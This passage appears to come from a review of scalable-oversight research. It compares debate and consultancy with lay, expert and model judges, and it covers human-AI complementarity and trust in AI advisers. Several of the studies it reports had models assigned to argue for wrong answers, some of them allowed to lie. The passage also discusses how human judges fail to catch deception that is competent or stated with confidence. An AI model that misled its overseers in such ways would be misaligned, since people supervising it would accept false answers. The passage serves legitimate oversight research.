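| Correct verdicts, debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts, consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average confidence in the correct answer, debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average confidence in the correct answer, consultancy | 82% | 70% |
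| Average web searches, debate | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Average web searches, consultancy | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Consultancy came out ahead by three verdicts in total, which could easily be chance. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers from consultants is more informative. The average confidence figures for right and wrong consultants imply that five consultants in the first pilot and two in the second argued for the wrong answer, and that the judges rejected all seven. With so few cases, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 35%.

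The judges did not need to understand much programming to do this, because the consultants argued badly. One defended a wrong output by appealing to the program's "metaphorical" analysis of sentences. Another stated that 14 is less than 5 and refused to explain. In one debate, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. Some judges could also work through an easy program themselves.

Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned a program that looks like a routine for converting numbers to another base. As printed in the account, it subtracts the base at each step rather than dividing by it, so for 8 in base 3 it returns 222 instead of the correct 22. A programmer who recognized the code's purpose but didn't read it line by line could have made the same mistake.

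The researchers stopped because they could not get the models to lie well. GPT-4 Turbo stayed vague however they prompted it. Claude 3 Opus refused if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct answer. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the debaters on the correct side then made mistakes. The search engine was little help, partly because some judges searched for the name of a variable, which means nothing outside the program. The researchers concluded that the test was invalid, because high accuracy in consultancy showed that the advisers were not exploiting what the judges didn't know. They therefore did not regard the result as evidence against debate.

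### Can a weaker model stand in for a lay person?

Experimenters usually choose a model as the weaker judge because it scores lower than the debaters on the same questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also used benchmark scores to measure the gap between judges and debaters, and found it widest for its human judges and for small open models. But a low score does not show what the judge lacks. Gemma and GPT-4o-mini had the same score on GPQA but performed very differently as judges.

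In the code experiment, Qwen3.5-35B only weakly resembled a lay person. It solves 65% of the contest problems by itself, so it was more like a junior programmer reviewing a senior colleague's work. The grid puzzles require no specialist training, so a model that fails them lacks reasoning ability rather than subject knowledge. Only the GPQA judges started from roughly where a lay person would, since they did no better than guessing.

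Weak models also fail in ways that many lay people would not. A model judge that can program imagined a line of code that was not there, while a person who could not program noticed that 14 is not less than 5. Khan and colleagues found that human judges on QuALITY were more accurate than the model judge after both debate and consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also found that debate helped human judges more than weaker models, on questions where no text was hidden from the judges. Debate has also helped people with questions outside stories and science. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. A poor result with a weak model is therefore not good evidence that lay people would fail.

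Using models as judges can also make debate look better than it would with human judges. In all the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic and judge came from the same model family, so they had more in common than an AI critic and a lay person would. A commenter on their post noted that such a judge might find the critic's arguments unusually easy to follow, or might share its blind spots.

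A stronger model is an equally imperfect substitute for a domain expert. It usually knows more about every subject and follows arguments better, whereas a chemist may be no better than a lawyer at spotting a contradiction. When stronger models judge better, it is unclear which advantage is responsible. Still, the experiments suggest that experts who know as much as the AI may gain little from hearing it argue and could be talked out of a correct answer, a prediction worth testing on people. Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself, and critics did not help judges who could already classify answers as well as the critics could.

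Kenton and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of a judge's knowledge when they gave the same judge model GPQA questions with and without the expert's explanation. The judge was otherwise unchanged, but the explanation also gave away the answer, which a chemist's training does not do. The New York researchers considered replacing their non-programmer judges with a model, but noted that a model good enough to judge well would probably know the answers, so it would have to imitate an intelligent person who knows nothing about programming.

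## Lay judges who begin with a correct or a mistaken belief

People often start with an opinion about matters of science and health, unlike judges asked about a story hidden from them, and that opinion may be wrong. A person who knows nothing about a question with two possible answers will be right about half the time. A person with a false belief will usually do worse, because the belief points to the wrong answer. This person also has to do more than learn a fact, because people tend to favour evidence for what they already think.

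Two studies recruited lay judges with correct and mistaken beliefs and asked for their answers both before and after they heard the arguments. Without the first answer, an experimenter cannot tell a judge who learned something from one who knew it already. Let *p* be the share of judges who are right at the start, *h* the share of those who then abandon the right answer, and *c* the share of the others who switch to it. The final accuracy is

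*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Judges who ignored the arguments and guessed the second time would have *h* and *c* both equal to one half, and their final accuracy would be about 50% whatever their initial accuracy.

### Mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used 68 judges, chosen from 650 people screened on Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true or false. The claims came from a dataset whose makers had checked them against scientific papers. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, made the arguments. It had access to reference sources, and judges could ask it questions. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

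The last two columns of this table follow from the published accuracy figures and the number of judges who changed their answers.

| Judges' views | Procedure | Right before | Right after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 13% | 43% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17% | 46% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 36% | 42% |
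| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 25% | 49% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Across all judges, it finished ten points ahead of consultancy (p < 0.01). The researchers stress debate's 15.2-point advantage among mainstream judges, about half of which came from consultancy making those judges worse. The 4.7-point advantage among sceptics was not statistically significant. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two topics, so the lead on climate was apparently closer to four.

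Before the debates, mainstream judges were right only two percentage points more often than sceptics. A correct general view is not enough to judge a specific claim correctly. For example, one of the true claims was that homemade cloth masks block airborne germs less well than surgical masks, which someone who trusts masks in general could easily reject.

In 140 consultancies, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges kept the right answer in only 49% of these sessions. Mainstream judges, whose general views were more accurate, kept it 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

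The acceptance rates suggest that the sceptics were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just harder to persuade. Across all sessions in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges accepted it 71% of the time and sceptics 53%. They accepted correct answers at similar rates, 86% and 82%. Discrimination, the difference between a group's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, was therefore about 0.15 for mainstream judges and 0.29 for sceptics. This difference is uncertain because each judge contributed several sessions. In a statistical model that allowed for this, the groups' accuracy in consultancy did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

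Consultancy also left judges with less accurate confidence than debate did. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% would have scored 0.25. Mainstream judges who started and finished with the wrong answer became 20 points more confident in it in consultancies, compared with 10 points in debates. High initial confidence only partly protected judges who started with the right answer. Those who were at least 70% sure still abandoned it in 27% of consultancies and 13% of debates.

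### Ten little-known developments

Nearly everyone had already heard arguments about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instead used ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, exascale computers and laboratory-grown models of embryos. Across its five experiments with human judges, 507 lay people recruited through Prolific each made one judgment. The researchers asked them not to look anything up.

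Judges first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. This choice determined whether they were grouped as holding a correct or a mistaken belief. They then answered a narrower question and rated their confidence. One such question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and gave up.

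The judges then read a debate or questioned a consultant and answered again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, with three turns of at most 100 words. The judges had no verified quotations. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side cited Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976, and the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

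In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, after a correction for the number of tests). In consultancy, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of judges:

| General belief | Procedure | Judges | Right before | Right after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Debate | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 2 of 29 | 6 of 18 |
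| Mistaken | Debate | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 2 of 9 | 13 of 36 |
| Correct | Consultancy | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 11 of 29 | 10 of 19 |
| Mistaken | Consultancy | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 7 of 12 | 6 of 20 |

Judges who began with a mistaken belief gained more from debate than the others, but they were no easier to correct. About a third of the wrong answers in each group changed to right ones, and the mistaken group started with twice as many wrong answers. Even after the debate, that group was right less than half the time.

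In consultancy, judges changed their answers about as often when they had been right (18 of 41) as when they had been wrong (16 of 39). If consultants defended each side equally often, the judges' accuracy of 48.75% means a discrimination of about −0.03, compared with about 0.5 for people judging consultancies about hidden stories. That would mean the judges in this experiment could not tell good advice from bad. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than in debate, where it rose from 58 to 68.

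### A gain that starts below 50%

The debate judges started with an accuracy of 41.3%, which is worse than random guessing. If they had all guessed at random after the debate, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and that increase of about 9 points is more than half of the reported gain.

The individual changes show that the debates helped, because judges were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Of the 92 judges, 23 changed their answer. Of these, 19 moved towards the truth and 4 moved away from it, for a net gain of 15. If they had been equally likely to change a right answer and a wrong one, about 13.5 would have moved towards the truth and 9.5 away from it, for a net gain of four. It is less certain that the judges ended up more accurate than chance, because with 92 judges, their final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points.

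The low starting accuracy also made the gain look larger than it would normally be. In two of the other experiments, judges read debates of the same kind before discussing them with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debates in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither gain was significant after correction. Judges with mistaken beliefs started at 30% and 33% in these experiments and at 20% in the main one, but finished at similar levels in all three.

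The three experiments had 324 judges in total, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. They corrected 58 wrong answers and abandoned 25 right ones. About ten points is therefore a better estimate of the gain than sixteen, and with this many judges the final accuracy is clearly above 50%.

Results for each belief group are much less precise. Each row of the table covers 32 to 48 people, so the final accuracies have margins of error of 13 to 17 points either way. None of the changes within a group was statistically significant after correction. The nine-point difference between the final accuracies in debate and consultancy has a margin of error of about 15 points.

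The questions also limit the result, because in all ten topics the correct general view is that the thing exists or that scientists are making progress on it. The mistaken judges all doubted an achievement, and a debater on the correct side could often name the aircraft or the computer. A debater may find it harder to correct people who believe in something that doesn't exist, since no single example would settle the matter.

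No domain experts checked the statements. One of the general statements counted as correct is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. Researchers have printed living tissue, but whether anyone has made a human organ this way depends on what counts as one. A specialist might well choose the other statement and be classified as a judge with a mistaken belief.

### Answering a different question afterwards

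A judge might learn the correct answer to one question but keep the mistaken belief that led them to the wrong one. To test this, the researchers had 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answer another about the same topic. For example, a judge who had read a debate about the American ban on supersonic flights might then have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

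Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. It rose from 31% to 48% among judges with mistaken beliefs and fell from 73% to 71% among the others. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate transfers, partly because the final accuracy was close to the 57.6% in the main experiment. But the estimated difference between those two accuracies ranges from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, and 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing. The second question may also have been easier than the first.

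The test was fairly easy because the researchers told the debaters to argue in line with the general statements. A debate about the ban was therefore also a debate about whether supersonic airliners had existed. A judge who accepted that they had existed could work out the answer about the crash without knowing anything more about aviation.

### Panels of judges

Voting produced the highest accuracy in the study. After the experiment, the researchers put judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

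Some of the larger gain comes from majority voting itself. If three judges are each independently right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is 37% when *p* is 41.3% and 61% when *p* is 57.6%. Voting moves a group's accuracy further from 50% than its members' accuracy, so a 16-point individual gain that crosses 50% becomes a 24-point group gain without anyone learning more. The 216 people in these groups improved by 13 points individually, and their groups improved by 19.

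Weighting votes by confidence made two more groups right both before and after the debate. This makes some sense, since judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% of the time for all judges. But when most of a group's members held the mistaken belief, the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time after the debate, compared with 86% when most held the correct one.

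Discussing a debate after reading it made people more confident but did not clearly improve their accuracy. When small groups discussed a debate online for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the fifth experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose by three points, which could be chance, and confidence rose by five.

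### Models told what to believe

Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the models already knew the answers to most questions. To get judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed models to hold them. After debate, the accuracy of these judges rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

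A model told to play someone with a mistaken belief may be able to give the right answer and only be following its instructions, so it is a poor substitute for a person who really holds that belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o judged debates while playing people with the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs. It was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

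Panels of models also differed from panels of people in that discussion changed their verdicts, sometimes for the worse. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges with the correct belief gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with the mistaken belief adopted the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, respectively.

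### Holding on to a right answer

Judges who started a debate with a correct general belief and the right specific answer usually kept that answer. In the three debate experiments on little-known developments, 103 of 117 such judges (88%) did so. Mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims did so 87% of the time. Of the 40 people who started with a mistaken general belief but the right specific answer, 29 (73%) kept that answer. This suggests that a correct belief helps a judge keep a right answer, though 40 people are too few to be sure.

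A correct initial belief helped judges much less when nobody else defended the right answer. Mainstream judges gave up the right answer in six out of ten sessions with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer. They may have been able to recognize a good defence of their view when a debater offered one, but not to come up with it themselves.

A domain expert should be better able to do this. One false statement in the study was that the Joint European Torus, a British fusion experiment, never produced any plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place. A fusion physicist would know that the machine had produced plasma for decades. A lay person who believes only that fusion has worked somewhere has no specific fact to dispute the claim with.

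Many of the judges classed as correctly informed may not have had a firm belief. They had chosen one of two statements about an unfamiliar topic, so a judge who guessed had an even chance of being classed this way. Before the researchers balanced the groups, about half the judges had chosen correctly, as would be expected if most were guessing. Judges' general and specific answers agreed 67% of the time, but a person can guess once and then answer the next question consistently.

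Mainstream judges in the COVID-19 debates abandoned 13% of their right answers and corrected 43% of their wrong ones. At those rates, debate improves accuracy only for a group that starts out right less than about 76% of the time. Specialists who started at 90% would fall to about 82%. If they corrected their mistakes at the same 43% rate, they would have to abandon fewer than one in 20 of their right answers to gain from the debate.

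## Lay people who question the AI freely, and what their own knowledge contributed

In the consultancies on COVID-19 and little-known developments, the AI defended answers that the researchers had assigned to it. Bowman and colleagues had tried a simpler arrangement in 2022, in which lay people questioned a chatbot freely and then chose an answer. They did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations and suggested that some of this success came from what the participants already knew rather than from skill at judging the model's claims.

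### The 2022 experiment

The chatbot was a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, far weaker than today's models. One group of lay people used it to answer questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions taken largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students. The other group answered QuALITY questions. They could see the story but had only five minutes to read and ask questions, while a proper reading would take 15 to 30 minutes. Each group had four people after one high scorer was excluded from each. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

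| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People questioning the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts (MMLU) or untimed readers (QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In one MMLU conversation, the question was about a farmer who sold land on condition that any later plots measure at least two acres and hold only single-family homes. The participant had to name this kind of condition. They first asked the model to define each legal term in the answer choices, which a property lawyer would not have needed to do. They then restarted the conversation, asked the model the whole question, and correctly chose "negative covenant".

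Participants recommended collecting facts before asking for an answer. They also advised asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question and restarting the chat between questions so that the model could not repeat itself. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

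Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every question, which nobody could do when supervising a model on questions whose answers are unknown. The feedback seems to have made little difference, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work. The model also raised people's average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible and were hard for them to check.

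### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

On MMLU, Recchia and colleagues found that longer conversations went with worse answers, the opposite of what one might expect if careful questioning explained the good results. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong (p = 0.013). Each additional message was associated with a 7% fall in the odds of being right. Accuracy was also lower when participants had restarted the chat at least once, although restarting was one of the recommended techniques. The same pattern appeared, more strongly, in a repeat of the experiment that Bowman's team had run with a better model. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues add that accuracy was highest when participants asked the model nothing.

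They suggest that, at least some of the time, participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise went along with the model. People who know the answer have little reason to ask anything, so the long conversations would be about questions that people could not answer themselves, where they depended on a model that was often wrong.

This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it before seeing the data. It also cannot show that long conversations cause mistakes, because hard questions probably lead to both. Participants can't have followed the rule strictly either, because simply deferring takes one message and they sent four or five even when they were right.

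Still, the rule alone could have produced a score like theirs. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. An unaided score of 57.2% then means they know about 43% of the answers. If they keep those and take the model's direct answer to the rest, and the model is right on 57.2% of the rest as well, they score 75.6%, close to their actual 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since questions people can't answer are probably harder for the model too, but it shows that people could reach 75% without spotting a bad argument.

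For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, almost five points below the real score, and conversation length made no difference there. Recchia and colleagues point out that the rule would have been of little use when nobody had time to read the story. Participants could still check the model's quotations against the text, which does involve judging what it said.

### Why the benefit shrinks as models improve

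The rule works because the person and the model know different things. Let *k* be the share of questions that the person answers without the model, *r* the person's accuracy on those questions, and *m* the model's accuracy on the same questions. On everything else, the pair gives the model's answer, so the pair's lead over the model alone is

*k*(*r* − *m*).

The table shows an invented example with 100 four-option questions. The person feels sure of 40 answers and gets 38 of them right, then guesses on the other 60 and gets 15 right.

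| Invented example | Right on the 40 the person feels sure of | Right on the other 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 38 | 15 | 53 |
| Weak model alone | 26 | 39 | 65 |
| Person with the weak model | 38 | 39 | 77 |
| Good model alone | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Person with the good model | 38 | 54 | 92 |
| Very good model alone | 39 | 58 | 97 |
| Person with the very good model | 38 | 58 | 96 |

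With the weak model, the pair correctly answers at least 12 more questions than either partner alone. The person's knowledge stays the same, but as the model correctly answers more of the questions the person knows, the pair's lead shrinks to two questions and then the pair falls behind. In all three cases, the person accepts every mistake the model makes on the other 60 questions.

In two later studies, a computer applied an explicit rule of this kind to decide whose answer to use. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had a Google DeepMind model and lay people separately check whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. The model was right 87.7% of the time. When its confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the lay people's majority verdict instead. On the 280 sentences where they did this, people were right 71.3% of the time and the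 model 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. This gain of 1.6 points matches the formula, since people led by about 11 points on 15% of the sentences. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these same sentences.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found almost no gain from combining lay people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions came from eight sources, including QuALITY, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The model alone scored 68.9%, and choosing between its answers and the lay people's by confidence gave 69.3%, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect choices would have raised the score to only about 78%. The model's confidence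 was also a poor predictor of which questions those were.

Xu and colleagues caution that the result could be very different with domain experts, especially on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. In the formula, an expert has a larger *k* and a higher *r*. A chemist could therefore improve on a model that a lay person can only defer to, but this advantage also disappears once the model knows as much chemistry as the chemist.

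### Questions that few lay people can answer

To see what people with little relevant knowledge can achieve by questioning an AI, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict formal grammar. They could question GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot, but could not search the web. The researchers taught them the techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended and told them that the model was right most of the time. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

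The researchers had planned to exclude people with professional experience in law or medicine or any knowledge of Lojban, but too few of the people they had screened came back. They opened the study to people they had not screened, so some participants may have known about law, medicine or Lojban.

Recchia and colleagues preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. As they predicted, people became more accurate after questioning the model, going from 55% to 71%. They also predicted that people would end up more accurate than the model alone, but the model's 75% was significantly higher (p = 0.007), so participants would have done better to accept its first answer every time.

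The answer-or-defer rule could still have given them a small lead over the model, which was right 75% of the time. With two options, an unaided score of 55% corresponds to knowing about 10% of the answers, and keeping those while deferring on the rest would have given about 77%. But people could not tell which answers they knew. When they said before the conversation that they were doing more than guessing, they were right only 60% of the time, so trusting their own opinion over the model's on those questions would usually have lowered their score. Bowman's participants apparently had an advantage here, because people answering exam questions often know the answer and know that they know it.

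Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong. Given their overall accuracy of 71%, they must have been right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. Their discrimination was therefore about 0.2, much lower than in the consultancies about hidden stories.

Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to find out how people had avoided the model's mistake. In 20 of them, the chatbot had switched to arguing for the correct answer. In 40, participants had caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. Most of the others were slips or lucky guesses. Questioning therefore helped some participants, but prior knowledge contributed almost nothing, since only one person reported having already known the answer. The researchers warn that catching contradictions would fail against a model that deceives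 competently or believes something false without contradicting itself.

### Arguments for both answers

Half of the 192 participants also read the model's argument for each option before asking questions, much like a single-round debate. They finished at 73%, compared with 69% for the others. In the preregistered test, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved (p = 0.43).

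In an exploratory analysis, the arguments helped when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). Kenton and colleagues had seen something similar with model judges, which rejected more of an adviser's wrong choices when an opponent argued against them. One possible reason is that reading both sides made people trust the model less. Those who had read the arguments did move less towards its answer, but greater distrust alone should also have lost them some correct answers, and Recchia and colleagues found no such loss. In the preregistered test, the arguments did not make people significantly better at moving towards right answers and away from wrong ones, so the benefit needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

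The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for people who had not read them. The researchers attribute this to a combination of people trusting the model easily and the model being good. People who had not read the arguments were more confident in the model's answers, three quarters of which were right.

### Twenty minutes of online research

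Seven minutes with a chatbot is little time to check a point of law. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers through Upwork and gave each 48 questions over several weeks, paying $17.50 a question. The questions covered the same four subjects. One question gave an English sentence about crying at a funeral and two Lojban translations that differed in a single verb, which a patient reader could look up in a dictionary. Domain experts had checked the questions, and the researchers reworded those on law and surgery so that a web search would not find the originals.

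For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each option. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and estimated the probabilities again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities. This was open consultancy, because the model chose its own answers. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

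The preregistered comparison found no benefit from these suggestions. People who received them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. In a second preregistered analysis, the probabilities they gave improved slightly less than the other group's (p = 0.010). Domain experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions the model had got wrong and thought that only 39% would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

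In an exploratory analysis, participants were more confident in the model's answers after doing their own research than after only reading the answers, including when the answers were wrong. Their written explanations suggest why. One participant became surer of a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another could not understand the legal material and sided with the model because it was usually right.

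Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is correct when the person searching might not recognize one. A wrong answer to a legal question can state every rule correctly but apply one to facts it doesn't fit. A lay person who looks up the rules will find them all confirmed, while a lawyer would be more likely to check whether each one fits the facts.

Participants also became more confident in the correct answers on average, but this alone would not show that research helped them tell right from wrong. If a model is right three times out of four, someone who becomes surer of all its answers will also become more confident in the correct ones on average. Participants moved less towards the model's wrong answers than towards its right ones, so they were not accepting everything. Another exploratory analysis found no sign in this study that the extra guidance helped when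 the model was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. This explanation is plausible, but they did not randomly assign anyone to do the research before seeing the model's answer, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from seeing the answer first.

The closest thing to such a comparison is a group of ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer. The researchers added this group without preregistering it and did not assign people to it at random. Its members averaged 73%, the same as people who saw GPT-4's answers, whereas GPQA's outsiders had scored only a little above chance with web access. Scores within the group of ten varied much more than scores among people who saw the answers. Two of the ten got 90% and 88%, better than any of the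 106 people who saw the model's answers, and two others got 50% and 58%. Always deferring to GPT-4 would have given a score of exactly 75%, and most people who saw its answers scored close to that. Its answers may have helped the weakest participants and held back the strongest, but ten people are too few to establish this.

### Evidence without a verdict

Showing people only the model's evidence may help if seeing its conclusion is what misleads them. Jain and colleagues tested this on the sentences their model was least sure about. All the lay raters could search the web, and different groups saw different parts of the model's work. Raters who saw none of it were right 69.3% of the time, while those who saw only the model's search results and the passages it had picked out were right 73.3% of the time (p = 0.023). Seeing this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the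 model had judged correctly and did not lower accuracy on sentences the model had misjudged.

Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing people reasoning for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate, avoided this harm but gave no overall benefit. When Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with explanations, accuracy similarly rose more on questions where the model's own answer was right (17 points) than where it was wrong (five points, not statistically significant).

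The best kind of help also changed as people gained experience. In a later round, the pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy across all sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference on the sentences the model was unsure about, and showing the full reasoning with the verdict and the model's confidence made the raters less accurate. Practice at checking facts is different from training in a subject, but seeing a model's verdict first might likewise hurt a domain expert's judgment more than it helps.

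### Participants with professional experience

Some of the freelancers in the study were not lay people. Of the 116 who took part, including the ten who worked without AI, 16 reported professional experience or advanced study in medicine and 10 in law, and three had learned an artificial language. Recchia and colleagues included this experience in their preregistered statistical model, which covered the participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, and found no significant effect.

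This is weak evidence on whether subject knowledge helps, because the model estimated the effect of medical experience across all 48 questions, and only 12 were about surgery. If doctors had put much higher probabilities on the right surgery answers but done no better on law and Lojban, the other 36 questions would have diluted the difference. A better test would compare people with and without medical experience on the surgery questions alone, especially the three that GPT-4 got wrong. Recchia and colleagues note that the strong bias they observed may not occur when expert judges find the answers easier to evaluate.

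## Judges' confidence and self-reported experience in two studies of 2026

Recchia and colleagues asked their freelancers about professional experience, but they had too few doctors and lawyers, and too few medical and legal questions, to learn much from the answers. In two studies from late 2026, larger groups of judges reported how sure they were and how much relevant study or practice they had. In one study, judges who were confident of a right answer were harder to talk out of it. Judges who reported more experience did not judge better in either study. But confident judges may know very little, and nobody checked the reported experience.

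### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 30 two-option questions. Fifteen questions were about physics, six about probability, five about general facts and four about logic. Many have surprising answers. For example, a helium balloon in a car that accelerates forwards moves forwards. Students in the first experiment got 49% of the questions right, which is no better than guessing.

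Participants first answered all the questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The AI adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and OpenAI's GPT-5 in the fourth. It was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and was allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. Depending on the participant's group, its answers in these conversations were always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant.

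Each conversation was much like a consultancy, except that the adviser had a track record that people could learn from. The adviser had no hidden text, so its advantage came from knowledge and skill in arguing. In three of the experiments the participants were psychology undergraduates, and nobody earned more for being right.

### With and without feedback

The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. "Feedback" means participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

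| Experiment | Feedback | Average initial confidence | Adviser always right before | Right half of the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

People learned to rely less on a bad adviser only when they received feedback. In the second experiment, 89% of students switched to the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row, almost the same share as for an adviser that had been right every time.

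These rates are so high partly because the fifth question in the first two experiments was one the student felt very unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test for the adviser because the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The adviser argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who switched made a mistake. Without feedback, 38% switched after four rounds of good advice and 48% after four rounds of bad advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

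Among judges given feedback, 67% of those who had received good advice gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 21% of those who had received bad advice. Judges in most consultancy experiments have no reason to think that the adviser is usually right. This result suggests that people using a good AI system, who do have such a reason, would miss more of its mistakes.

Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message giving the adviser's answer. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Most of the adviser's influence therefore came from what it said in support of its answer.

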